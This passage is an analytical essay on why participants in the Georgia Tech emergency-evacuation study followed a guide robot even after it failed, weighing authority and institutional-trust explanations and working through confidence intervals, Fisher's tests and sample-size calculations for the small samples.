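The motives would also have led to different behavior here. A person who wanted to look sensible would have had good reason to avoid the room, but one who was only trying to finish the task would have gone in or, if that seemed absurd, waited for better instructions.

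The reply is reasonable, but it makes the explanation very hard to refute. If both following and refusing are taken as evidence that participants did what they thought the researchers wanted, nothing anyone did in the hallway could count against it. Only separate evidence of what participants thought the researchers wanted can solve this problem. Researchers could describe the back exit to one group of students and the dark room to another, and ask each group what the study was about. The reply would be much more convincing if the first group thought the researchers wanted people to follow the robot and the second thought they wanted people to catch it making a mistake.

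## Following the robot as the experimenters' representative

People can follow a robot because they assume its directions come from whoever is in charge, even if they don't trust its navigation and have no theory about the study they are in. Similarly, hotel guests follow a porter who waves them toward a side door during a fire alarm because they assume the hotel sent him. They believe there is a fire and aren't trying to please a researcher, and they probably haven't thought about whether the porter is good at finding his way.

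Following the robot as the experimenters' representative differs from responding to demand characteristics. Someone who wants to be a good participant has to think about what the study needs, and should stop caring about that once they believe the building is on fire. But a real fire gives people more reason to follow a robot they see as representing the experimenters, because that is when they most want instructions. A reader of Schneier's post, jayson, suggested this explanation when he called the robot a "proxy for the authority figure who told them to follow the robot".

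### What the robot may have stood for

The simplest possibility is that staff had asked participants to follow the robot and never told most of them to stop, so conscientious people kept following it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers suggested similar explanations: participants may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment. Concern about completing the experiment is a demand-characteristics explanation, but people can also keep following an instruction without thinking about the experiment at all.

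However, the instruction covered only the walk to the meeting room. The Monitor reports that the team told participants it was also testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room, but that test ended when they arrived. To apply the instruction in the smoke, participants would have had to treat a request to walk behind a robot as a rule to go wherever its arms pointed.

The robot may also have had authority of its own, given to it by the researchers or the building's managers, as an employer gives authority to a security guard. This is the most natural meaning of "authority figure", the researchers' phrase in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A commenter called blake gave an unflattering reason for respecting such authority. If something terrible happened, a lawyer might later ask why you had ignored the clearly labeled guide robot.

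In 2021, Wagner recommended that an evacuation robot "be seen as an authority figure", with police-style lights, forceful gestures and commands, and that designers avoid a childish or overly commercial look. He considers it acceptable for the robot to demand that people leave, since the aim is to save their lives, but not to threaten them. Yet he also treats the percentage of people who follow a robot as a measure of their trust in it. A robot that looked like an authority figure could raise that percentage without convincing anyone that its directions were better.

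The exit signs also had the building's authority behind them, so this explanation has to account for why people followed the robot instead. Chelloveck, the commenter who compared the robot to an electronic road sign, said that drivers obey temporary signs over permanent ones, electronic signs over both, a human flagger over any sign, and a police officer over the flagger. He expected that a sign blinking "THIS WAY" would have produced exactly the same result. If he is right, the experiment shows little about robots in particular.

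Participants may also have reasoned that competent people would not install a guide that leads anyone into danger. This explanation best fits the participants who told the researchers that nobody would program a robot to mislead people, since that remark is about the programmers. Ernie Van Meter, another commenter, compared the robot to an alcoholic uncle who lies compulsively. He would not take the uncle's advice on most things, but if the uncle said there was a fire and led the way to the back door, he would follow, because the uncle doesn't want him dead.

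The comparison also shows that this reasoning is mistaken about risk, because an engineer with good intentions wouldn't sabotage a robot but could still give it the wrong map. Getting lost on the way to a meeting room is evidence about competence, so a participant who was thinking only about the makers' intentions would have seen no reason to worry. This could explain why the circuitous walk made no visible difference.

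### The staff apology

In some sessions, the robot stopped moving and a staff member told the participant, "I apologize. The robot is broken again," then sent them down the hallway and to the left. At least some of the ten people in the Broken and Immobilized conditions heard this, and eight or nine of the ten followed the robot's directions when the smoke appeared.

The apology seems to withdraw the researchers' endorsement of the robot. It replaced the instruction to follow the robot with a new one, from a person, that left the robot out. The word "again" implied that staff knew of earlier faults, so they could hardly be vouching for it. If people had followed the robot only because of the original instruction, most of these participants should have gone back to the door they knew. They didn't, which is the best evidence against that version of the explanation.

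But a staff member who apologizes for a robot also takes responsibility for it. Participants learned that someone was watching and would step in when the robot failed, so they could reasonably expect the same if it pointed the wrong way in a fire. The apology also covered only the walk to the meeting room. Nobody told participants to ignore the robot in an emergency, and when they came out, it was standing in the hallway with its lights on. Staff could have removed it if they thought it was useless.

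A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on which way a participant took the apology. Let *s* be the chance, in the participant's mind, that competent staff are checking where the robot points, and *r* the chance that the robot would be right with nobody checking. If staff who are checking always correct a mistake, then

P(direction is safe) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

| What the participant has seen | *s* | *r* | Chance that the direction is safe |
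|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drove straight to the room | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Robot got lost | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| Robot broke down, and the apology suggests that staff are supervising it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Robot broke down, and the apology suggests that staff have given up on it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

A participant who thinks the known exit has a 0.7 chance of being safe follows the robot in every case but the last. In both breakdown cases, the participant has the same very low opinion of the robot, and only their opinion of the staff differs.

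The supervision reading is weaker if participants believed in the fire, though it doesn't strictly require disbelief. In a real fire, staff may have left the building or be unable to see the robot through the smoke, so a participant who believed in the fire should have lowered *s* when the alarm went off. A participant who thought the fire was part of the session could much more easily assume that somebody was still watching over the robot.

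The Monitor quotes the researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". In these sessions, a person apologized and told participants plainly that the robot was malfunctioning, but most followed it anyway. If they took the announcement as a sign of good supervision, a warning that a robot is faulty would also have to make clear that nobody is checking its directions.

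### Obedience to people and to robots

Milgram's experiments show how much obedience depends on who gives an order and from where, although whether participants believed in the shocks is a separate problem. In the most quoted version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) gave the strongest shock with the experimenter in the room. When he gave his orders by telephone, only about one in five did, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had asked for. In another version, the experimenter left and a man who seemed to be an ordinary volunteer took over giving the orders, and four of 20 participants obeyed him to the end. Moving the study from Yale to a run-down office building in Bridgeport, with no visible link to the university, had a smaller effect, and 19 of 40 participants still gave the strongest shock.

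So the experimenter's presence and role seem to have mattered more than the name of his institution. That is a problem for the idea that absent researchers governed what people did in the smoky hallway, where no staff were in sight. The closest match is Milgram's telephone version, in which most people disobeyed. But Milgram's participants had a strong reason to disobey, because they could hear another person protesting. Walking to a back exit hurts nobody else, and even weak authority may be enough when people have so little reason to resist it.

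Milgram also tried two experimenters of equal standing who began to disagree partway through, one telling the participant to stop and the other to continue. None of the 20 participants went to the end, and 18 stopped at the point where the disagreement began. At Georgia Tech, the robot and the exit sign indicated different routes from the start, and all 26 people in the main study followed the robot. Either they did not regard the two as equals, or they had not noticed the sign, as Wagner reports of most participants, and so were not choosing between two authorities.

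The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific project and thought the work was worth doing, not because they were unable to resist an order. Part of their evidence comes from the experimenter's scripted prompts. The last prompt, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is the closest to a plain order, and in a partial replication by Jerry Burger, nobody who heard it continued. In Haslam and Reicher's own experiments, which used a much milder task, appeals to the value of the science were more effective than orders at keeping people going.

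If the shared project is research, Haslam and Reicher's account comes close to Orne's good participant. But in a fire, the shared project could be getting everyone out, and people might follow the robot because it seemed to be on their side. That would favor a robot that gives people a reason over one that imitates a police officer, contrary to Wagner's recommendation. The online message experiment supports their account a little, since more people followed the robot when it claimed to know the closest exit than when it called itself an emergency robot.

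Experiments in which a robot gives the orders are closer to the evacuation case. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, compared a human experimenter with a robot one. According to Discover's *Apparently we all welcome our new robot overlords*, the experimenter was either a 27-year-old man or a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall, both called Jim, who told people to rename hundreds of image files, changing "jpg" to "png". People obeyed the robot less than they obeyed the man.

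Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended this work to a remote-controlled robot and to robots with different bodies. About half of the participants continued a tedious task under a robot's direction even after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found that neither the robot's body nor whether people thought it was acting on its own had an effect on obedience. Obedience seemed more closely related to how much authority people saw in the robot. This gives the representative explanation some support, because it suggests that a robot's standing can matter more than what kind of machine it is. But the evidence is a correlation, and people who have obeyed a robot for a long time may decide afterward that it must have had some authority.

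Much of this does not carry over to a robot that only points. The robot in the hallway gave no spoken orders and could not answer objections. Participants made one choice, probably within seconds, whereas Milgram's participants raised the shocks step by step and the people renaming files had time to get bored and argue. The earlier findings still suggest that people will accept a machine in the experimenter's role, though many refuse it. About half of them kept at a dull task for a robot they could argue with, while everyone in the main evacuation study went to the back exit when a robot merely pointed there. Obedience alone is unlikely to explain this difference. It probably helped that the robot was pointing to a way out, which participants wanted.

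Compliance seems to have dropped most in the Incorrect Guidance condition, where the robot directed people into a dark room. This also suggests a limit to the authority explanation, since a robot with real authority should have been able to send people into the room.

### Trust in an institution and trust in a machine

Participants may have gone to the back exit because staff had told them to follow the robot, or because they tend to obey anything that looks official. They could have done so without forming any belief about whether the exit was safe. Both explanations therefore compete with the researchers' explanation of overtrust, since they account for compliance without trust in the robot.

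A participant who was confident in the people behind the robot did have a belief about safety. In the calculation above, someone who saw the robot get lost thought it had a 0.3 chance of being right on its own, but thought its direction had a 0.86 chance of being safe. If nobody was checking the robot, that person relied on it far more than its reliability warranted, which meets the definition of overtrust. But the mistake was about the staff, so showing people more of the robot's failures would do little to correct it, while telling them that the robot was unsupervised could change their minds at once.

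People make the same mistake when no robot is involved. Wagner notes that during the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, loudspeaker announcements told evacuees to return to their desks. Anyone who obeyed was relying on the people who ran the building, so it would be odd to describe this as overtrust in the loudspeaker. In the Georgia Tech Research Institute's account, Robinette asked whether people would leave their babies with a robot carrying a "child-care robot" sign. That surely depends a great deal on where the robot is. Parents might leave a child with one in a licensed nursery, because they trust the nursery, but refuse to do so with the same robot in a parking lot.

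Participants who thought there were people behind the robot's directions were also right. A hidden researcher controlled it, and in four of the five conditions the researchers had it point to a real exit. Someone who assumed the university would not let its robot send them into danger was right about the university. The exception is the Incorrect Guidance condition, where the researchers deliberately had the robot give wrong directions, which participants said nobody would program a robot to do. Wagner would like first responders to be able to take over evacuation robots remotely. If that becomes normal, following a robot that got lost earlier could be sensible, because a firefighter might now be steering it.

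Participants still had reason to limit their confidence in the institution. According to the Monitor, they knew the robot was being tested, which implied that its makers did not yet know how well it worked. They therefore had little basis for Chelloveck's assumption that somebody must already have shown the robot to be suitable, at least for finding a room. They could have assumed that the emergency function was finished, but nobody had told them so.

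### Separating the robot from the people behind it

Experimenters can vary the institution behind the robot by naming who deployed it. Weerawardhana and colleagues named a fire marshal in their pilots, but the figure they measured was already so high that it could hardly rise. Taking authority away from the robot would be more useful.

| Change to the experiment | If people follow an instruction | If people respect the robot's position | If people rely on its makers or staff | If people trust the machine itself |
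|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff say at the meeting room that the robot's part is over | Far fewer follow | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Robot has no link to the researchers or the building | Far fewer follow | Far fewer follow | Far fewer follow | Little change |
| Staff say that nobody monitors the robot | Little change | Little change | Far fewer follow | Little change |
| An equally official human makes the same errors | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fewer follow the human |

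To end the instruction, staff should say only that the participant has finished with the robot. If they added that people may leave by any door, they would also remind participants of the exits, and a drop in compliance could then come from the reminder. If the robot is to have no link to the researchers, participants would have to come across it by themselves. It could perhaps be a delivery robot belonging to an outside company, but participants would still need to see it get lost before the alarm.

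Jon, who thought that participants might have assumed the robot had been repaired, proposed a comparison with a human guide. A person would get lost on the way to the room, a colleague would step in, and the same person would later stand in the smoke and point. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the robot, because a human guide can see flames and wants to survive, which are good reasons to follow one who got lost earlier. Schneier asked about a man in a hazmat suit, a woman in a business suit and an obviously panicky student, and his question suggests an improvement. Researchers could use both a human and a robot, and make each look official in some sessions and unconnected with the building in others. If looking official made most of the difference, people would be following whoever seemed to be in charge. If people followed the robot more than the human regardless of how official either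 looked, the explanation would have to be their beliefs about robots.

The Georgia Tech group had already written two messages that could help test this explanation, for its online work on trust repair. In one, the robot apologized for the slow trip and said it had had trouble seeing the room but had fixed its camera. In the other, it said its programmers had given it the wrong map and that it now had the right one. The robot admits a fault and reports a fix in both messages, but it blames the people behind it only in the second. If participants in a real building were relying on those people, they should be more reluctant to follow the robot after the second message than after the first.

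## What samples of 26, 5, 5 and 6 people can show

The evidence for or against each of these explanations comes from very few people, and small groups can be unanimous by chance. If one person in ten would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, a group of 13, like the one in the circuitous condition, would still have no refusals about a quarter of the time.

### How low the true rate could be

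If everyone who might have volunteered had gone through the circuitous condition, some percentage would have followed the robot. The 13 actual participants give an estimate of that true rate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could reasonably be. If the study were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would include the true rate.

The Clopper-Pearson (or "exact") interval suits small groups because it uses the exact probability of each possible count. It excludes any true rate that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time.

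When everyone in a group follows the robot, the arithmetic is short. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* people follow is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which that chance equals 0.025, so

lower limit = 0.025^(1/*n*).

The lower limit on the rate of following is 0.87 for the 26 people in the main study. It is 0.75 for the 13 in the circuitous condition, so up to a quarter of such people might refuse to follow a robot that had got lost. Even when all five people in a group follow the robot, the true rate could be less than half.

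| Group | Followed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, both arms | 26 of 26 | 87% to 100% |
| Either arm alone | 13 of 13 | 75% to 100% |
| Broken | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| Immobilized | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| Incorrect Guidance | 2 of 6 | 4% to 78% |
| Everyone who had seen a failure | 24 of 29 | 64% to 94% |
| All participants | 37 of 42 | 74% to 96% |

The rows for the three follow-up conditions are inferred from the published totals, using the most natural split. The last two rows combine people who faced quite different situations, so they describe only this mix of conditions and would change if the researchers had tested more people with the dark room.

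The interval for the circuitous condition also depends on all 13 people having noticed the failure. When Robinette and colleagues tested ways for a robot to fail in their online mazes, they dropped one in which it circled an obstacle, because people needed several loops to realize anything was wrong. In another version, the robot searched endlessly for the exit, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. The robot in the building circled only twice, although it also entered a wrong room. If eight of the 13 recognized this as a failure, roughly the proportion who did so in the virtual office, the relevant result is eight out of eight and the lower limit falls to 63%.

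The four people missing from the usual totals could also change the estimate. Engadget reports that 30 people started out, which fits the 26 in the main study plus these four. Counting the two who never left the meeting room as not following gives 26 of 28 and an interval from 76% to 99%. Counting all four as not following gives 26 of 30 and an interval from 69% to 96%, but this understates how many people follow the robot if the researchers removed people for reasons unrelated to it.

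### Why equal results do not show that failure had no effect

Everyone in both arms of the main study followed the robot, so the observed difference between the arms is zero, but the true difference could still be large enough to matter.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare small groups on a yes-or-no outcome. It gives a *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference between the groups at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05.

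Even if everyone in the efficient condition had followed the robot, at least five of the 13 people in the circuitous condition would have had to refuse for the difference to be significant. Suppose exactly five had refused. If the robot's earlier driving made no difference, those five would have refused in either condition, and only luck put them all in the same one. There are 65,780 ways to pick five people out of 26, and in 1,287 of them all five come from the circuitous condition, so the chance of that is about 0.020. Doubling it to allow for the opposite result, with all five in the efficient condition, gives *p* = 0.039. With four refusals, *p* is 0.096.

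A study's statistical power is its probability of detecting a real effect. The middle column below gives the main study's power for various true rates of following the robot after a failure, assuming that everyone follows a robot that has guided them well.

| True rate of following after a failure | Chance of at least 5 refusals among 13 | Chance that all 13 follow |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 25% |
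| 80% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 35% | 1% |
| 50% | 87% | 0.01% |
| 24%, as in the virtual office | Over 99.9% | About 1 in 114 million |

The researchers had good reason to expect a large effect after their simulations, and 13 people per arm were plenty to detect one that size. If the drop had been only to 70%, the study would have missed statistical significance about two times out of three.

The result is still informative despite the low power. If the true rate of following were 70%, there would usually be too few refusals for significance, but all thirteen people would follow the robot only 1% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence against a drop to 70%, but very weak evidence against a drop to 90%.

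Earlier research suggests how large an effect to expect. Robinette and colleagues cite a review by Hancock and colleagues of 11 papers on trust in robots, in which a robot's performance correlated with trust at 0.34. If performance were as strongly correlated with following, and 95% of people followed a robot that had performed well, about 69% would follow one that had performed badly. This estimate is rough because the review covered trust in general, not evacuations. Still, the detour in the building seems to have had a smaller effect on what people did.

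It may have had a larger effect on what they thought. When nearly everyone is at the top of a scale, the scale can't measure differences between them. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. In the hallway, someone who was sure of the robot and someone who barely preferred it to the known exit each counted as one person following.

A finer measure would have helped, such as how long people hesitated or whether they looked back toward the door they had come in by. For their later experiment with smoke alarms, Nayyar and colleagues fitted a floor with cameras and tracked each person's position 40 times a second to build models that predict how evacuees move. Similar recordings from Atlanta might have shown that people in the circuitous condition paused longer before setting off, which would be evidence of lost confidence even though all of them followed.

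### The drop in the dark room

Compliance was lower in the follow-up conditions. R&D World's totals imply that 11 of the 16 people in those three conditions followed the robot, compared with all 26 in the main study (Fisher's test on the pooled totals, *p* = 0.005). But the follow-up conditions differed from the main study in several ways, so the difference could have more than one cause.

Attributing the result to the dark room requires a count for the Incorrect Guidance condition alone. The most natural reading is that two of the six people followed the robot, though three is possible. Four or more is unlikely, because *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports only that most of these people did not leave the way they had entered, which would be an odd way to describe a majority following the robot.

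| Incorrect Guidance compared with | *p* if 2 of 6 followed | *p* if 3 of 6 followed |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 26 of 26 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| Circuitous condition, 13 of 13 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Broken and Immobilized, 9 or 8 of 10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The contrast with the main study holds under either count, but the contrast with the breakdown conditions does not, since moving one person changes *p* from 0.04 to 0.30. This is unfortunate because participants in the breakdown conditions had also been given strong reasons to doubt the robot before the emergency, whereas half of those in the main study had seen it work perfectly.

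The result also depends on counting the two people who waited beside the robot as not following it. If they are grouped with the two who followed it to the dark room, four of six stayed with the robot. Comparing that with the main study gives *p* = 0.03, and comparing it with the nine of ten in the breakdown conditions gives *p* = 0.52. Counting the two who waited as not following still seems right, but it is a judgment.

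Choosing comparisons after seeing the results is also a problem. Five conditions form ten pairs, and picking the most striking pair produces a small *p*-value more often than the usual threshold suggests. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. The difference between the dark room and the main study still passes, though only narrowly if three of the six followed, but the *p*-value of 0.04 for the breakdown conditions does not. Robinette and colleagues rightly called the follow-up conditions "exploratory", since these tests can suggest what to study next.

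*P*-values are also easiest to interpret when people are assigned to groups at random. Wagner's slides list 13 people in each arm of the main study but don't show how the researchers assigned them. Random assignment is plausible, but it can't have covered all five conditions, because the researchers added the other three only after they knew the main result. They therefore recruited the 16 follow-up participants later. By then, some could have heard about the smoke from friends, or the hidden operator could have become better at steering the robot. If the researchers ran the three follow-up conditions side by side, such changes would have affected all three. The changes could then more easily explain a difference between the follow-up and the main study than a difference between the dark room and the breakdowns.

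The most likely reason for the drop is still that the dark room looked like a bad place to go. People seem to have considered where the robot was sending them, at least when they could see the problem. We can't tell whether the robot's earlier failure contributed, because the researchers never had a robot that had made no mistakes point to the dark room. People who had seen the robot perform perfectly might have refused to climb over furniture just as often.

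### What the counts rule out

The counts rule out, for this setting, the researchers' original prediction that most people would abandon a robot that had got lost. If that were true, it would be very unlikely for all 13 to follow it. Including the breakdown conditions, 21 or 22 of the 23 people who had seen a failure followed the robot when it then pointed to a real exit (lower confidence limits 72% and 78% respectively). Most volunteers in this building would evidently follow a robot that had failed a few minutes earlier, if its directions looked reasonable.

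The samples also rule out the idea that people will follow a robot wherever it points, since five people did not. They are too small to show precisely how often people refuse when the directions look bad. Two of six people followed such directions, so the true rate of refusal could be anywhere from 22% to 96%.

The counts cannot rule out any of the five explanations as a contributor, because overtrust and its rivals don't predict specific rates and each is compatible with a rate close to 100%. Counts can help separate theories that predict different rates. If one theory predicted that 99% of people would follow the robot and another predicted 90%, the first would produce 26 out of 26 about 77% of the time and the second about 6%, so the main study would favor the first by roughly 12 to 1. If two explanations predict the same rate, a larger sample would not help separate them.

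The explanations can also work together. The total would be the same if ten of the 26 trusted the robot, nine saw no other way out and seven wanted to finish the study, or if every one of them had a little of each reason. Robinette told the medical-device trade publication MD+DI that there were many possible reasons why participants assumed the robot would work as claimed in an emergency, including that they had taken the first "good enough" option they saw.

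Wagner and colleagues later wrote that the group's work had "definitely demonstrated" a tendency to overtrust evacuation robots, but acknowledged that many factors remained unexplored. The experiment definitely demonstrated only a high rate of compliance in one setting, and several of the unexplored factors are rival explanations for that compliance.

### Limits that more participants would not remove

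Robinette says in WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016) that participants came into "a building on campus". All 42 therefore faced the same hallway, and anything peculiar to it affected everyone. As evidence of how people behave in buildings generally, the study has a sample of only one building. The rate might fall well below 87% in a building with a bright exit sign opposite the meeting room, and the interval doesn't account for that. Testing another thousand people in the same hallway would only make the estimate for that hallway more precise.

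Most participants were also college students. Georgia Tech Research Institute says the researchers hoped to learn later whether people's responses depend on education or demographics. The smoke-alarm experiment by Nayyar and colleagues recruited a somewhat wider group, aged 20 to 65 with an average age of 28.5, and excluded the experimenters' close acquaintances and anyone recruited for the group's previous studies. Twelve of the 14 people in the condition they analyzed followed the robot, which gives an interval from 57% to 98%. The high rate was therefore probably not peculiar to one campus hallway, but this robot had not failed beforehand, so we can't tell from this result how a wider group would respond to a failure.

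Volunteers of any age also know they have signed up for research. In his 2021 paper, Wagner warned that researchers cannot assume laboratory results show how people will react in a real emergency. A larger laboratory sample would narrow the interval, but it still would not show whether people behave the same way in a real fire.

The experiment also lacked comparison groups in which people met the smoke alone, with only a sign, or with a human guide who had got lost, and more participants would not make up for that. If 70% of people would have gone to the back exit just to avoid the smoke, the robot changed the choice of at most 30%. If all 13 people also followed a lost human, the finding would be about guides in general.

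### How many people a better experiment would need

The required number depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose that 95% of people follow a robot that has guided them well, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 80% after a failure. A standard formula for the number of people per group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.875 × 0.125) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20)]² / (0.95 − 0.80)².

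The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.875 is the average of the two rates. The terms in the brackets are 0.917 and 0.383. Squaring their sum gives 1.69, and dividing that by 0.0225 gives just over 75, so each group needs about 76 people. Fisher's test is more conservative than this formula and would require about 88 per group.

| Following after good guidance | Following after a failure | People needed per group |
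|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 15 |
| 95% | 70% | 36 |
| 95% | 80% | 76 |
| 95% | 90% | 435 |

The main study, with 13 people per arm, was close to the right size for the top row only. Two groups of 76 would take 152 people, almost six times as many as took part. To separate the effect of an earlier failure from the effect of a bad destination, researchers would need four groups of 76, or 304 people, because robots with good and bad records would each have to point some people to a real exit and others to the dark room.

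Paying 304 people $10 each would cost $3,040. Running the sessions would be harder, because each one needs a new participant, a smoke-filled hallway and a hidden operator. A long series also gives rumors about the experiment time to spread. Splitting the work among several campuses would keep each series short and test whether the result holds in more than one building.

Another solution is to give participants a more attractive alternative to the robot, so that losing confidence in it is more likely to change what they do. In Nayyar and Wagner's online experiment, mistakes by a robot that led the way reduced following much more when a crowd ran in the other direction. By the same formula, detecting the drop takes about 29 people per group with the crowd and about 152 without it. Actors walking toward the known exit could have a similar effect in a real building. They would lower compliance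 in every group, but the comparison between a robot that had failed and one that had not would still be fair because everyone would see the same actors.
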